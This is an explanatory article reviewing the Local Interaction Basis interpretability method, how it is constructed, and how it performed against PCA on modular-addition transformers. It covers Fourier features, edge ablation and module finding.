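# What the local interaction basis found in toy networks and language models

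## What is the local interaction basis, and how was it tested?

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a method for redescribing a neural network's internal activity as quantities that a person can hope to understand one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published it in May 2024. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and reports tests on four networks: a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that does addition modulo 113, a small classifier for the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs, and the language models GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M. The code library, *rib (LIB)*, and some of the paper's figures use the method's earlier name, RIB.

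### Activations, features and axes

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and the next layer computes its own list from these. A layer of 60 neurons produces 60 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, or vector, in a 60-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

Researchers don't have to keep those axes. A map can give a place's position as distances north and east or, if the grid is turned by 45 degrees, as distances north-east and south-east, without moving the place. A basis is a set of just enough axes to describe every point. A change of basis rewrites the same activations along different axes, and if the reverse change is applied to the next layer's weights, the network computes exactly what it did before.

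Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Other directions in the activation space might work better. Researchers call the quantities they are looking for features, but the term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property a human can understand, but leaned towards a third definition: a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. In LIB, a feature is a single direction in a layer's activation space, and the hope is that it stands for a quantity the network represents and uses.

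The standard way to choose new axes is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then repeats this for directions at right angles to those already found, until it has one for every dimension. PCA therefore ranks directions by variance within one layer, regardless of whether any later layer depends on them.

That information is in the Jacobian, a table of derivatives with a row for each number in the next layer and a column for each number in this one. An entry of 3 means that a small change to the number in this layer changes the number in the next layer by three times as much. In a network with nonlinear steps, the table differs from input to input, so a dataset gives one Jacobian per input.

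### The bet behind the method

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the network can tolerate this noise because rarely active features are seldom active together. A set of directions with more members than the space has dimensions, like the pentagon, is called overcomplete.

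LIB assumes that features do not form an overcomplete set, or at least that one can ignore it if they do. Bushnaq and colleagues saw two possible explanations for why neurons do not line up with features. The features could form an overcomplete set, or they could form an ordinary basis at an angle to the neurons. They tested the ordinary basis because an overcomplete set is more complicated to work with. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis*, a short post about the work on the forum LessWrong, also gives a strategic motive. The team wanted a bet "decorrelated with other research in the field", much of which then used sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from an overcomplete set. The post also concedes that allowing for superposition might find more interpretable features.

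The local interaction basis also rests on the hope that features in adjacent layers have sparse connections. Two adjacent layers with 768 dimensions each, the width of GPT2-small, have almost 590,000 pairs of directions that could influence one another. A researcher can follow a computation from feature to feature if only a few of these pairs interact in the right basis. If nearly all of them do, the computation is hard to follow even with well-chosen features. Connections could be sparse even if the features don't form an ordinary basis, and *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later pursued sparse interactions among overcomplete features.

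Both ideas grew out of a companion paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. In it, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. Suppose two activations in a layer are always equal, and the next layer multiplies one by a weight *a* and the other by a weight *b* before adding them. Only the sum *a* + *b* affects the result, so interpreting *a* alone would mean interpreting an accident of training. They name three sources of degeneracy: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients that flow back to it, and neurons that switch on and off for exactly the same inputs. They argue that a description of the network that removes this degeneracy should have fewer interactions.

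Bushnaq and colleagues prove a version of this, but not for LIB in general. For simple networks with ReLU neurons (which output zero for any negative input and pass positive input through unchanged), they construct a description with at least one absent interaction for every degree of freedom that comes from dependent activations or from neurons that switch together. They call this construction cumbersome and do not recommend it for practical use. LIB is the practical substitute, and it handles dependent activations and dependent gradients but not neurons that switch together. Their proof about LIB itself applies to networks whose layers are purely linear, where each feature connects to exactly one feature in the next layer. Real networks are not linear, so whether LIB gives sparse interactions in them had to be tested by experiment.

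### How to build the basis

The method requires each layer to depend only on the layer before it. In a transformer, a running total called the residual stream carries information around the attention and MLP components (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain layers of neurons). Bushnaq and colleagues therefore join the residual stream and the output of whatever component runs beside it into one vector, and treat that vector as the layer. They also absorb the constant terms, or biases, into the weights by adding an activation that always equals 1. These changes do not affect the network's behaviour.

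The construction then has two steps per layer.

The first step is PCA with rescaling, also called whitening. It subtracts the average activation, rotates to the principal components, discards directions along which the activations do not vary, and divides each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. Every remaining direction then has variance 1, even if the axes are rotated again, so the choice of directions in the second step can be based purely on their effect on the next layer.

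The second step computes the Jacobian for every input, with this layer's whitened coordinates as columns and the next layer's already computed LIB features as rows. It then stacks these Jacobians into a single tall matrix and takes its singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are perpendicular directions in the current layer, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer over the whole dataset, and the singular values measure the strength of that effect. The last part of the step rotates the axes to these directions, discards those with a singular value of practically zero, and multiplies each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

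Written as one formula, the new activations are

f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U H f

which one reads from right to left. H subtracts the mean from the original activations f, U rotates to the principal components, and D^(−½) divides by the standard deviations (leaving out directions where that would mean dividing by zero). V rotates to the singular vectors, and Λ^½ multiplies by the singular values. V and Λ come from the matrix M, the average of JᵀJ over all inputs, where J is the Jacobian for one input.

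Each Jacobian uses the next layer's finished features, so the procedure has to run backwards from the last layer to the input. The last layer has no later layer to align with, so its basis is simply PCA without the rescaling. A feature that matters to the output gets a large scale, so the earlier features that feed it produce large derivatives and get large scales in turn. The companion paper's original version aligned every layer directly with the final one. "Local" refers to the switch to aligning each layer with the next, which takes less compute.

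For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1, and the next layer computes a single number, 3 times the second coordinate. PCA ranks the first coordinate highest because it has 99% of the variance. LIB starts by dividing the first coordinate by 10, so that both have variance 1. In these units, the Jacobian is (0, 3), M has 0 and 9 on its diagonal, and the singular values are 0 and 3. LIB therefore drops the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 3, leaving one feature that equals the number the next layer computes.

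In that example, the principal components were already the right axes, and LIB only dropped one. Now suppose the next layer instead computes 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 3 times the second. In whitened units the Jacobian becomes (1, 3), because whitening divides the first coordinate by ten and so multiplies its weight by ten. The only direction with a nonzero singular value is now a mix of one part first coordinate to three parts second. PCA would still give two features, each connected to the output, while LIB gives one feature with one connection.

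The trick always works with a single output, but it may fail with many outputs and many inputs, because the best axes for one input may be poor ones for another. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any single input, and that using them for the stacked matrix is "a guess of the best basis for the full dataset". They had no proof for the general case. Stacking does avoid cancellation, since M adds up squares, so a direction that raises the next layer's activations on some inputs and lowers them on others still counts as important. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a related step that averages the Jacobians first and then splits the singular vectors into "live" and "quiet" directions.

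This takes a lot of computation in transformers, because a feature at one position in a text can affect features at other positions. The Jacobian therefore needs an entry for every pair of features at every pair of positions. To save computation, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply the outputs at the different positions by random signs, add them up, and differentiate the total. Squaring the result and averaging over many texts approximates the sum they want. They used one random draw per text throughout, reasoning that for a fixed amount of computation, an extra text is always more useful than an extra draw.

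### How strongly do two features interact?

Bushnaq and colleagues draw an interaction graph to show which features influence which, because the basis alone does not show this. The graph's nodes are the features of each layer, and its edges connect features in adjacent layers, with thicker edges showing stronger influence.

They measure the strength by integrated gradients. A plain derivative describes only what a tiny nudge would do at the current activations, and it can be misleading wherever the next layer is nonlinear. Integrated gradients start with the whole activation vector at zero and scale it up in a straight line to its actual value, averaging the derivative along the way. Multiplying the average by the feature's actual value gives its attribution:

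A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫₀¹ (∂F_i/∂z_j at z = αf(x)) dα

Here f_j(x) is the value of feature j for input x, F_i is the function that computes feature i of the next layer, and α runs from 0 to 1. If the next layer multiplies two features with values 4 and 5, the formula credits each with 10, and the credits add up to the product, 20. Multiplying each value by the derivative at the endpoint would credit each feature with 20, counting the product twice. For ReLU layers, the derivative is constant along the line, so evaluating it once is enough. The authors use the same shortcut in language models for GELU, a similar but smoother function.

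Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a method with five properties, including completeness, which means that the credits add up to the whole, and sensible behaviour when the axes change. They chose integrated gradients because no other method has all five. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, arrive at the same method from four different sets of axioms. This is decent support for the choice, but only for people who accept the axioms, and it applies to one input at a time.

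To summarise an edge's attributions over thousands of inputs, the authors take their root mean square. They square the attributions, average the squares over the dataset and take the square root. A simple average would let positive and negative attributions cancel. In the two-coordinate example, the surviving feature has an average of zero, so its average attribution is also zero, even though it completely determines the output. The root mean square gives that edge a strength of 3. These averaged strengths no longer add up to a meaningful total, and they show only how strong an interaction is, not what it does.

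### The edge ablation test

The graph can be used to test how many of its edges the network needs. If the basis has sparse interactions, the network should work without most of them. The test has to simulate removing an edge, because an edge is not a part of the network that can be deleted.

To remove the edge from feature *j* in one layer to feature *i* in the next, one computes the next layer twice, first with *j* set to zero and then with *j* unchanged. One keeps the value of *i* from the first computation and the values of all other features from the second, so that only *i* loses the influence of *j*. The rest of the network then runs as usual. To remove many edges at once, one gives each feature in the next layer its own list of inputs to set to zero, which can take as many passes through the layer as the next layer has features.

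The test ranks the edges by strength, finds how many of the weakest can be removed while accuracy or loss stays within a set limit, and reports how many are left. It uses a bisection search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers and takes 10 to 20 rounds. The limit is 99.9% accuracy for modular addition, a drop of at most 0.1 percentage points in accuracy for the image classifier, and a rise of at most 0.1 in cross-entropy loss for the language models. Bushnaq and colleagues call the language-model limit arbitrary and relatively large. Because the limits differ, edge counts can be used to compare two bases for the same network but are of little use for judging whether one network is sparser than another.

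One weakness of the test is that it removes edges in order of strength, which is only a proxy for importance. If an important edge has low strength, the test removes it early and stops while many unnecessary edges remain, so the count is an upper bound on the number of edges needed. The removal order also complicates the comparison between bases. An edge's strength grows with the scale of the feature it points to, and LIB sets that scale by downstream importance, which PCA cannot do. The test therefore can't show whether a lower count for LIB comes from better directions, a better ordering of the edges, or both.

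More generally, ablation may put the network in states that never occur in normal use. LIB measures its coordinates from the average activation, so setting one to zero replaces it with its average, which is a fairly mild change. But different features of the next layer then receive different versions of the previous layer, possibly in a combination that no real input produces. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say the technique is common and seems to work.

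Later research on other interventions suggests how much this matters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three popular ways of altering activations all push them away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Harmful shifts activate pathways that natural inputs never use, and the network gives the expected answer by the wrong route. How often that happens seems to depend on the model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one optimised intervention's successes on a grammar task did so. The paper's detector is much less reliable when every neuron stays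 within its usual range and only the combination is unusual, which is the kind of disturbance one would expect from cutting edges. For this reason I would not rely on the absolute number of edges, but the comparison between the two bases is more reliable because the problem affects both.

### Modules and the baseline

The last step of the analysis looks for modules, which are groups of features that connect strongly to each other and weakly to everything else. A module might correspond to a circuit, a part of the network that does one job. The companion paper gives a theoretical reason to expect modules. Training favours degenerate solutions, in which some parameters can change without affecting what the network computes. When two parts of a network do not interact, making such changes in one part does not limit the changes possible in the other, so a modular network should have more degeneracy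 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues say this argument holds all else being equal, and that real networks may lack good modular solutions.

The LIB team used the Leiden algorithm to find the groups. Traag, Waltman and van Eck designed it to divide large networks of any kind into communities, and proved in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2018) that each community it returns is connected, which an older, popular method could not guarantee. The algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity score, which compares the total weight of the edges inside groups with the weight expected from how well connected each node is overall.

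For the modularity analysis, the LIB team divided each edge's strength by that of the weakest edge the network needs, as found by the ablation test, and took the logarithm. An edge 10 times as strong as that cutoff gets a weight of 1 (in base 10), and one 1,000 times as strong gets 3. This follows a calculation in the companion paper, in which links between two modules through separate features add up roughly by their logarithms, so several moderate links tie modules together more than a single very strong one. The team would have preferred to measure how many nodes one must remove to separate two groups, but that takes too long to compute. They describe the modularity analysis as a first proof of concept.

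Every experiment uses PCA as the baseline. LIB is PCA plus a rotation and rescaling by the Jacobians, so the comparison shows what the extra step adds. But PCA is a weak baseline. Bushnaq and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders gave the most human-interpretable features at the time, yet they did not measure LIB against them. Outperforming PCA would show that information about the next layer improves a basis, but not whether an ordinary basis is the right kind of description.

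## Did the basis recover the Fourier features of a network that does modular addition?

A fair test of LIB needs a network whose features are already known, and such networks are rare. One is a small transformer that adds modulo 113 (the result is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7). Networks trained on this task represent numbers by sines and cosines, so Bushnaq and colleagues could check whether LIB's directions match individual waves, and whether they do so better than PCA's.

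### The network and its training

The design comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues, who first worked out the algorithm in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network has a single transformer layer, with a residual stream 128 numbers wide, four attention heads of width 32 and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens. At the equals sign it outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest logit is its prediction.

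There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five networks that differed only in random seed, each on 30% of the pairs for 60,000 passes through the data. The researchers computed the PCA and LIB bases from the same 30%. All five networks also reached 100% accuracy on the other 70%, so they cannot simply have memorised the training answers. About a third of the way through training, the loss on unseen pairs dropped sharply. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to generalising grokking.

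### How to add with a clock

On an ordinary clock, three hours after ten is one o'clock. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours. Each number *a* becomes an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is the whole number of turns the hand makes as *a* runs from 0 to 113. There are 56 different frequencies, since *k* and 113 − *k* give the same cosines.

The algorithm begins in the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector, which supplies the cosine and sine of both angles. The network then multiplies these numbers together and combines the products:

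cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

These are the coordinates of the sum on the clock face. The remainder takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number only adds *k* full turns. Last, the network scores every candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

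For a given candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so the output weights can compute this step as a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only if *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, which makes *c* the right answer.

With a single frequency, the right answer beats some wrong candidates by a tiny margin. At *k* = 14, for example, the candidate eight away from the right answer sits next to it on the clock face (14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn of 113) and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Other frequencies arrange the candidates differently. If the network adds up the scores for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the candidate eight away gets about 1.4.

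Those five are the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their main network. A sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance of its logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss. Removing the five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency, which PCA should keep but LIB should discard because later parts of the network hardly used it.

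### What later research says about the algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the clock and described a rival. They trained similar networks with constant attention, which can only average the two inputs. The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, in the direction *w*(*a*+*b*)/2 or the opposite one, and the MLP then doubles the angle. The logits become

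|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

so the network is less sure of its answer when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The name "pizza" refers to the slices of the disc into which the averages fall. Zhong and colleagues found that strong attention favoured the clock, while weak attention and wide layers favoured the pizza. Bushnaq and colleagues used ordinary learned attention and expected the clock.

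More recent work casts doubt on that expectation. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59, some with learned attention and some with constant attention. They also downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They sorted MLP neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. In both kinds of network, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as in the pizza. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

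How can a network multiply if its attention only adds? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain this for two-layer networks without attention. After training, each neuron responds to one frequency, with some phase φ, and receives

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)

Their theory uses neurons that square their input, which is easier to analyse than ReLU. Squaring a cosine doubles its angle, so the neuron's output contains a term in cos(*w*(*a*+*b*) + 2φ). It also contains unwanted terms, but the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, and the output weights carry a phase of 2φ. When the network adds up the neurons, the unwanted terms cancel and leave

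cos²(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

up to a constant. This is much like the pizza formula. It even predicts a particular flaw. Summed over all frequencies, the formula also favours the wrong answers 2*a* and 2*b*, though each gets only half the score of *a* + *b*.

The accounts therefore differ mainly in where the multiplication happens. In the clock account, attention does much of it, while in the newer account, attention adds the two waves and the MLP does the multiplication. In both accounts, the MLP outputs waves in *a* + *b*.

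The network that Bushnaq and colleagues copied may lie between the clock and the pizza. The clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the clock formula explained only about 75% for a single circle, while the pizza formula explained 99%. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that learned attention removes some of the pizza's dependence on *a* − *b*. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, examined the public version of Nanda and colleagues' network. It gives the correct answer for all 12,769 pairs, but its MLP does not multiply exactly at any of the five frequencies. Exact multiplication would turn a small circle of inputs into a small circle of outputs, whereas the network typically produces an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide. This distortion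 has almost no bearing on how far the correct answer scores above the others, and it concerns inputs between the whole numbers, which the network never receives.

The clock nevertheless remains the standard account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses it to describe Nanda and colleagues' network, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) calls the algorithm for addition fully reverse-engineered. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report testing which procedure their five networks use.

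The accounts agree that the network works with a few frequencies and keeps them mostly apart, which is the important point for LIB. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that a single frequency describes most first-layer neurons well across many designs and training settings. They also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which fits the handful that researchers find out of the 56 available. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes the language model Llama 3.1 8B using Fourier features for addition too.

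### Giving a direction a Fourier label

A direction in the network's activation space has one value for each pair of inputs, *x* and *y*. Bushnaq and colleagues recorded these values for all 12,769 pairs, which gives a 113 by 113 grid. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. Some waves depend on *x* or *y* alone, and others depend on combinations such as 7*x* + 7*y*.

Different waves are uncorrelated over the full grid, so their variances add up to the total variance, and each wave's share is proportional to the square of its amplitude. The label "70% cos(7x+7y) + 30% cos(31x+31y)" describes a direction in which a wave of frequency 7 in x+y accounts for 70% of the variance and a wave of frequency 31 accounts for the rest. The label omits the factor 2π/113 and each wave's phase, which is how far it is shifted.

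Because the label omits the phase, two different directions can have the same label. Any shifted wave is a mixture of a cosine and a sine at the same frequency, and the algorithm needs both because they are the two coordinates of a point on the circle. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore expected up to two pure features per frequency. A network with five frequencies would need about ten features, far fewer than the 128 dimensions of its residual stream. It can represent them without superposition, so LIB's assumption of an ordinary basis should hold.

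The researchers also expected each feature before the attention layer to carry a single frequency. Suppose one feature mixed frequencies 7 and 31, and attention multiplied it by a wave of frequency 7 in the other input. The result would include cos(31*x*) cos(7*y*), which is half the sum of cos(31*x* + 7*y*) and cos(31*x* − 7*y*). Neither term depends only on *x* + *y*, so neither helps to find the sum. This reason doesn't apply closer to the output, because the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, only takes weighted sums and can separate mixed frequencies without creating cross-terms.

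Bushnaq and colleagues measured how monosemantic a feature is by the share of its variance that its largest Fourier term explains. They wrote the product cos(7*x*) cos(7*y*) as a single term when this made the label shorter, although it is the sum of two waves, one in *x* + *y* and one in *x* − *y*.

The paper describes no such allowance for the sum cos(7*x*) + cos(7*y*), which the newer accounts predict between attention and the MLP. Such a feature has only one frequency and would be easy to interpret, but its largest term explains only half its variance, so a strict threshold would count it as a failure. This should affect LIB and PCA alike, so the comparison between them should still hold, but the absolute counts may make both bases look less tidy than they are.

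### Directions that later layers do not use

LIB's clearest advantage in this experiment was that it left out directions the rest of the network doesn't use. Bushnaq and colleagues drew the interaction graph for each seed in both bases and inspected the first 25 features between attention and the MLP. They looked for features with visible incoming edges but no visible outgoing ones, meaning that the earlier layer produced the feature but nothing later seemed to use it.

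They report about 14 unused directions for PCA and 3 for LIB across the five seeds. Their PCA list adds up to 15: four in seed 0, two each in seeds 1 and 2, one in seed 3 and six in seed 4. The discrepancy hardly matters, since they call the count rough and expect some false positives. PCA had more unused directions than LIB in every seed. LIB had one each in seeds 0, 2 and 4 and none in the other two.

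PCA numbers its directions from zero in order of decreasing variance, and all the unused directions on the list are numbered 15 or higher. PCA's leading directions were therefore all in use, so LIB's advantage is among directions with less variance. Bushnaq and colleagues say the unused directions explain a "non-trivial fraction" of the variance, but do not give the fraction for any of them.

The test also favored LIB, because LIB ranks directions by their effect on the next layer and outgoing edges measure the same effect. Many unused directions near the top of the list would have indicated an error in the construction. The result does confirm that the ranking works in a real, nonlinear network. It would be stronger evidence if the team had also removed the 15 PCA directions and shown that the network still answered correctly.

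PCA and LIB differed more in the last layer before the output. In all five seeds, PCA kept many directions there that had no connection to the output, and LIB did not. These directions may come from older information that the residual stream carries past the MLP. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the logits depend almost entirely on what the MLP produces, so this older information keeps varying but barely affects them.

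Bushnaq and colleagues call PCA's failure in this layer "in some sense trivial". The only step left is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, and PCA doesn't account for which directions that matrix will discard. Running PCA after the matrix could fix this. There is no such simple fix between attention and the MLP, because the next step is nonlinear and information may be left over from earlier steps. The smaller difference, 15 against 3, is therefore the better evidence for LIB.

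### Directions that carry a single wave

The other test measured how easy it is to interpret the directions a basis finds. For each seed, Bushnaq and colleagues took the top ten features in each of three layers (after the embedding, after attention and before the unembedding). They counted how many of these 30 features had a single Fourier term explaining more than 90% of the variance.

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Total |
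|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB is ahead of PCA by six features out of 150, but only because of seed 4, where it leads by eight. The two bases tie in three seeds, and PCA has two more features in seed 0. Without seed 4, the totals are 61 for LIB and 63 for PCA.

LIB seemed to have an advantage in the layer just after the embedding, where single-frequency features matter most, but not in the other two layers. The team traced this advantage to seed 4 as well. They conclude that LIB features "are not clearly more monosemantic than PCA features".

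PCA's good results are not surprising on this task. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all pairs of inputs, so PCA will separate them if a network stores them in perpendicular directions and at different strengths. Zhong and colleagues had already seen this in their networks, where each of the first three pairs of principal components of the embedding arranged the numbers in a circle. Their network with learned attention still answered every question correctly when they kept only those six components. PCA may be a weak baseline in general, but LIB had little room to improve on it here.

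The same reasoning might explain what went wrong with PCA in seed 4. If two frequencies have nearly the same strength, mixtures of their waves have about the same variance as the pure waves, so PCA can't reliably separate them. LIB also uses the Jacobians, so it might still separate them. PCA also had the most unused directions in seed 4. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not explain this seed, and one such case in five is too little evidence to estimate how often LIB would succeed where PCA fails.

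Both bases recovered much of the Fourier structure. The interaction graph that Bushnaq and colleagues display makes LIB look better than this, with directions that mostly belong to frequencies 49, 38 and 36. They say they picked it because it was the simplest of the five.

The paper summarizes its results inconsistently. It opens the results section by calling LIB features "about as interpretable as PCA features", and cites the addition network as part of the evidence. In the conclusion, it says that LIB gave "more interpretable" representations on toy models, including the addition network and the image classifier. For the addition network, the counts by seed support only the first statement.

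## Did the basis make interactions in the addition network sparser or more modular?

LIB's directions were hardly easier to interpret than PCA's in the addition network, but the main hope for the method concerned the connections between directions. Bushnaq and colleagues tested these connections in the same five networks by removing features or edges and counting how many each network needed to stay above 99.9% accuracy on pairs it had not seen in training. That threshold allows at most eight wrong answers out of roughly 8,900.

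### How many features and edges did the network need?

When the team removed whole features, LIB tended to need slightly fewer features than PCA, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the seed.

LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks. Across the MLP, LIB needed fewer in three networks and PCA in two. Results were similar at other accuracy limits. Bushnaq and colleagues call the attention result "tentative evidence" that LIB can find sparser interactions, and say the MLP result is not clear-cut. They chart the counts for every seed but give exact numbers only for LIB in seed 0, which needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP.

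The residual stream has 128 dimensions, so two adjacent layers have up to 16,384 pairs of features that could interact. The network in seed 0 needed less than 1% of them, but much of this sparsity may only reflect how few features the task requires. If twelve features in one layer all connect to eleven in the next, they form 132 edges, so a count of 133 could describe either a dozen densely connected features or many more sparsely connected ones.

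The comparison with PCA has the same problem. Suppose PCA needs twelve features per layer and LIB needs eleven. If every feature connects to every feature in the next layer, PCA has 144 edges between the two layers and LIB has 121, even though LIB's interactions are no sparser. LIB tended to need fewer features, so some of its advantage across attention may come from this. Dividing each edge count by the number of possible edges among the features the network needs would test this, but the paper doesn't report that ratio.

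LIB may do better across attention than across the MLP because attention is closer to linear, and the proof that LIB gives one-to-one connections applies only to linear layers. In the newer accounts of modular addition, attention mostly adds the two inputs' waves, which is close to linear, and the MLP does the multiplication. The Jacobians across the MLP would then change more from input to input, and LIB has to use a single set of axes for all of them. This explanation is speculative. Bushnaq and colleagues don't propose it, and in the older clock account attention does much of the multiplying.

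In the MLP comparison, LIB needed fewer edges in three networks and PCA in two, but the result is somewhat worse for LIB than that count suggests because the test probably put PCA at a disadvantage. PCA keeps many directions before the unembedding that have no effect on the output. Edges into those directions can still be strong, and the test removes the weakest edges first, so it may keep strong edges that don't affect the output.

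### What can five networks show?

If the two bases were equally good and each network were a coin toss, LIB would win all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, and three or more with probability (10 + 5 + 1)/32 = 1/2. The MLP result is therefore no evidence that LIB is better, since one basis must win at least three of five networks if there are no ties.

The attention result is weak evidence for LIB. Even if LIB were no better than PCA, it would have about a 6% chance of winning in all five networks for at least one of the two layers, assuming the layers are independent. Five straight wins are also compatible with a modest advantage, since a method that beat PCA in 55% of such networks would win five in a row about 5% of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, which matters more to anyone who wants to read the graph.

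More seeds would have helped a lot, since the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about 0.1% if each result were a coin toss. Networks this small take so little compute to train that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds.

### The published graph and its modules

In every account of the algorithm, the network keeps its frequencies mostly separate. A good module finder should therefore group the features by frequency.

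In the interaction graph that Bushnaq and colleagues chose for the main part of their paper, the modules mostly separate the network's three most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. The graph marks the modules by colour and has three columns of features, from after the embedding, after attention and before the unembedding. It leaves out all the features and edges that the network can lose while staying at 99.9% accuracy.

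The authors picked this network for its simplicity, and they note that LIB works particularly well on it. They also tuned the module finder for it, lowering the Leiden algorithm's resolution setting from the default of 1 to 0.5. This setting controls how much stronger than expected a connection must be before grouping two features raises the algorithm's score. For example, if two features have a connection of weight 1 and the expected weight, given their other connections, is 1.2, grouping them changes the score by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 at the default setting. At 0.5, the change is 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. A lower setting therefore tends to give fewer and larger modules.

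Tuning is harmless for illustrating what a good result looks like, but it is a problem for discovering structure. The researchers already knew that the modules should match frequencies, and they would have no such answer to tune towards in an unfamiliar network.

The modules in the other four networks were less clear, and Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their algorithm doesn't achieve its goals reliably. They don't give a score for how well the modules match the frequencies in any network, or discuss whether modules built from PCA directions match worse. That comparison matters because PCA found about as many single-frequency directions as LIB in four of the five seeds, so LIB may have contributed little to the good example.

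The drawing also makes the network look more modular than it is under the edge weights the module-finding algorithm uses. Line widths in the graph are proportional to the square of an edge's strength, which matches the way the labels describe variance, while the algorithm uses the logarithm of edge strength. If one edge is 10 times as strong as the weakest edge the network needs and another is 100 times as strong, the stronger one is drawn 100 times as thick as the other but has only twice the weight in the algorithm. Weak links between frequencies can therefore be nearly invisible in the drawing and still cause the algorithm to put features in the wrong module.

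The logarithms come from the companion paper's calculation of how links between modules add up, which assumes that the links act independently. Bushnaq and colleagues expect such independence to be rare in practice and offer the result as a starting guess. By this calculation, the network should be divided to minimise the sum of the logarithms between modules, but the Leiden algorithm maximises a different score.

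The modules could therefore be unreliable because of the basis, the edge weights, the algorithm or the network itself. The network is the least likely cause for this task, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found groups of neurons that they could study as units. But they found them only by sorting neurons by frequency, which requires knowing that frequency matters. LIB's module finder was supposed to work without that knowledge.

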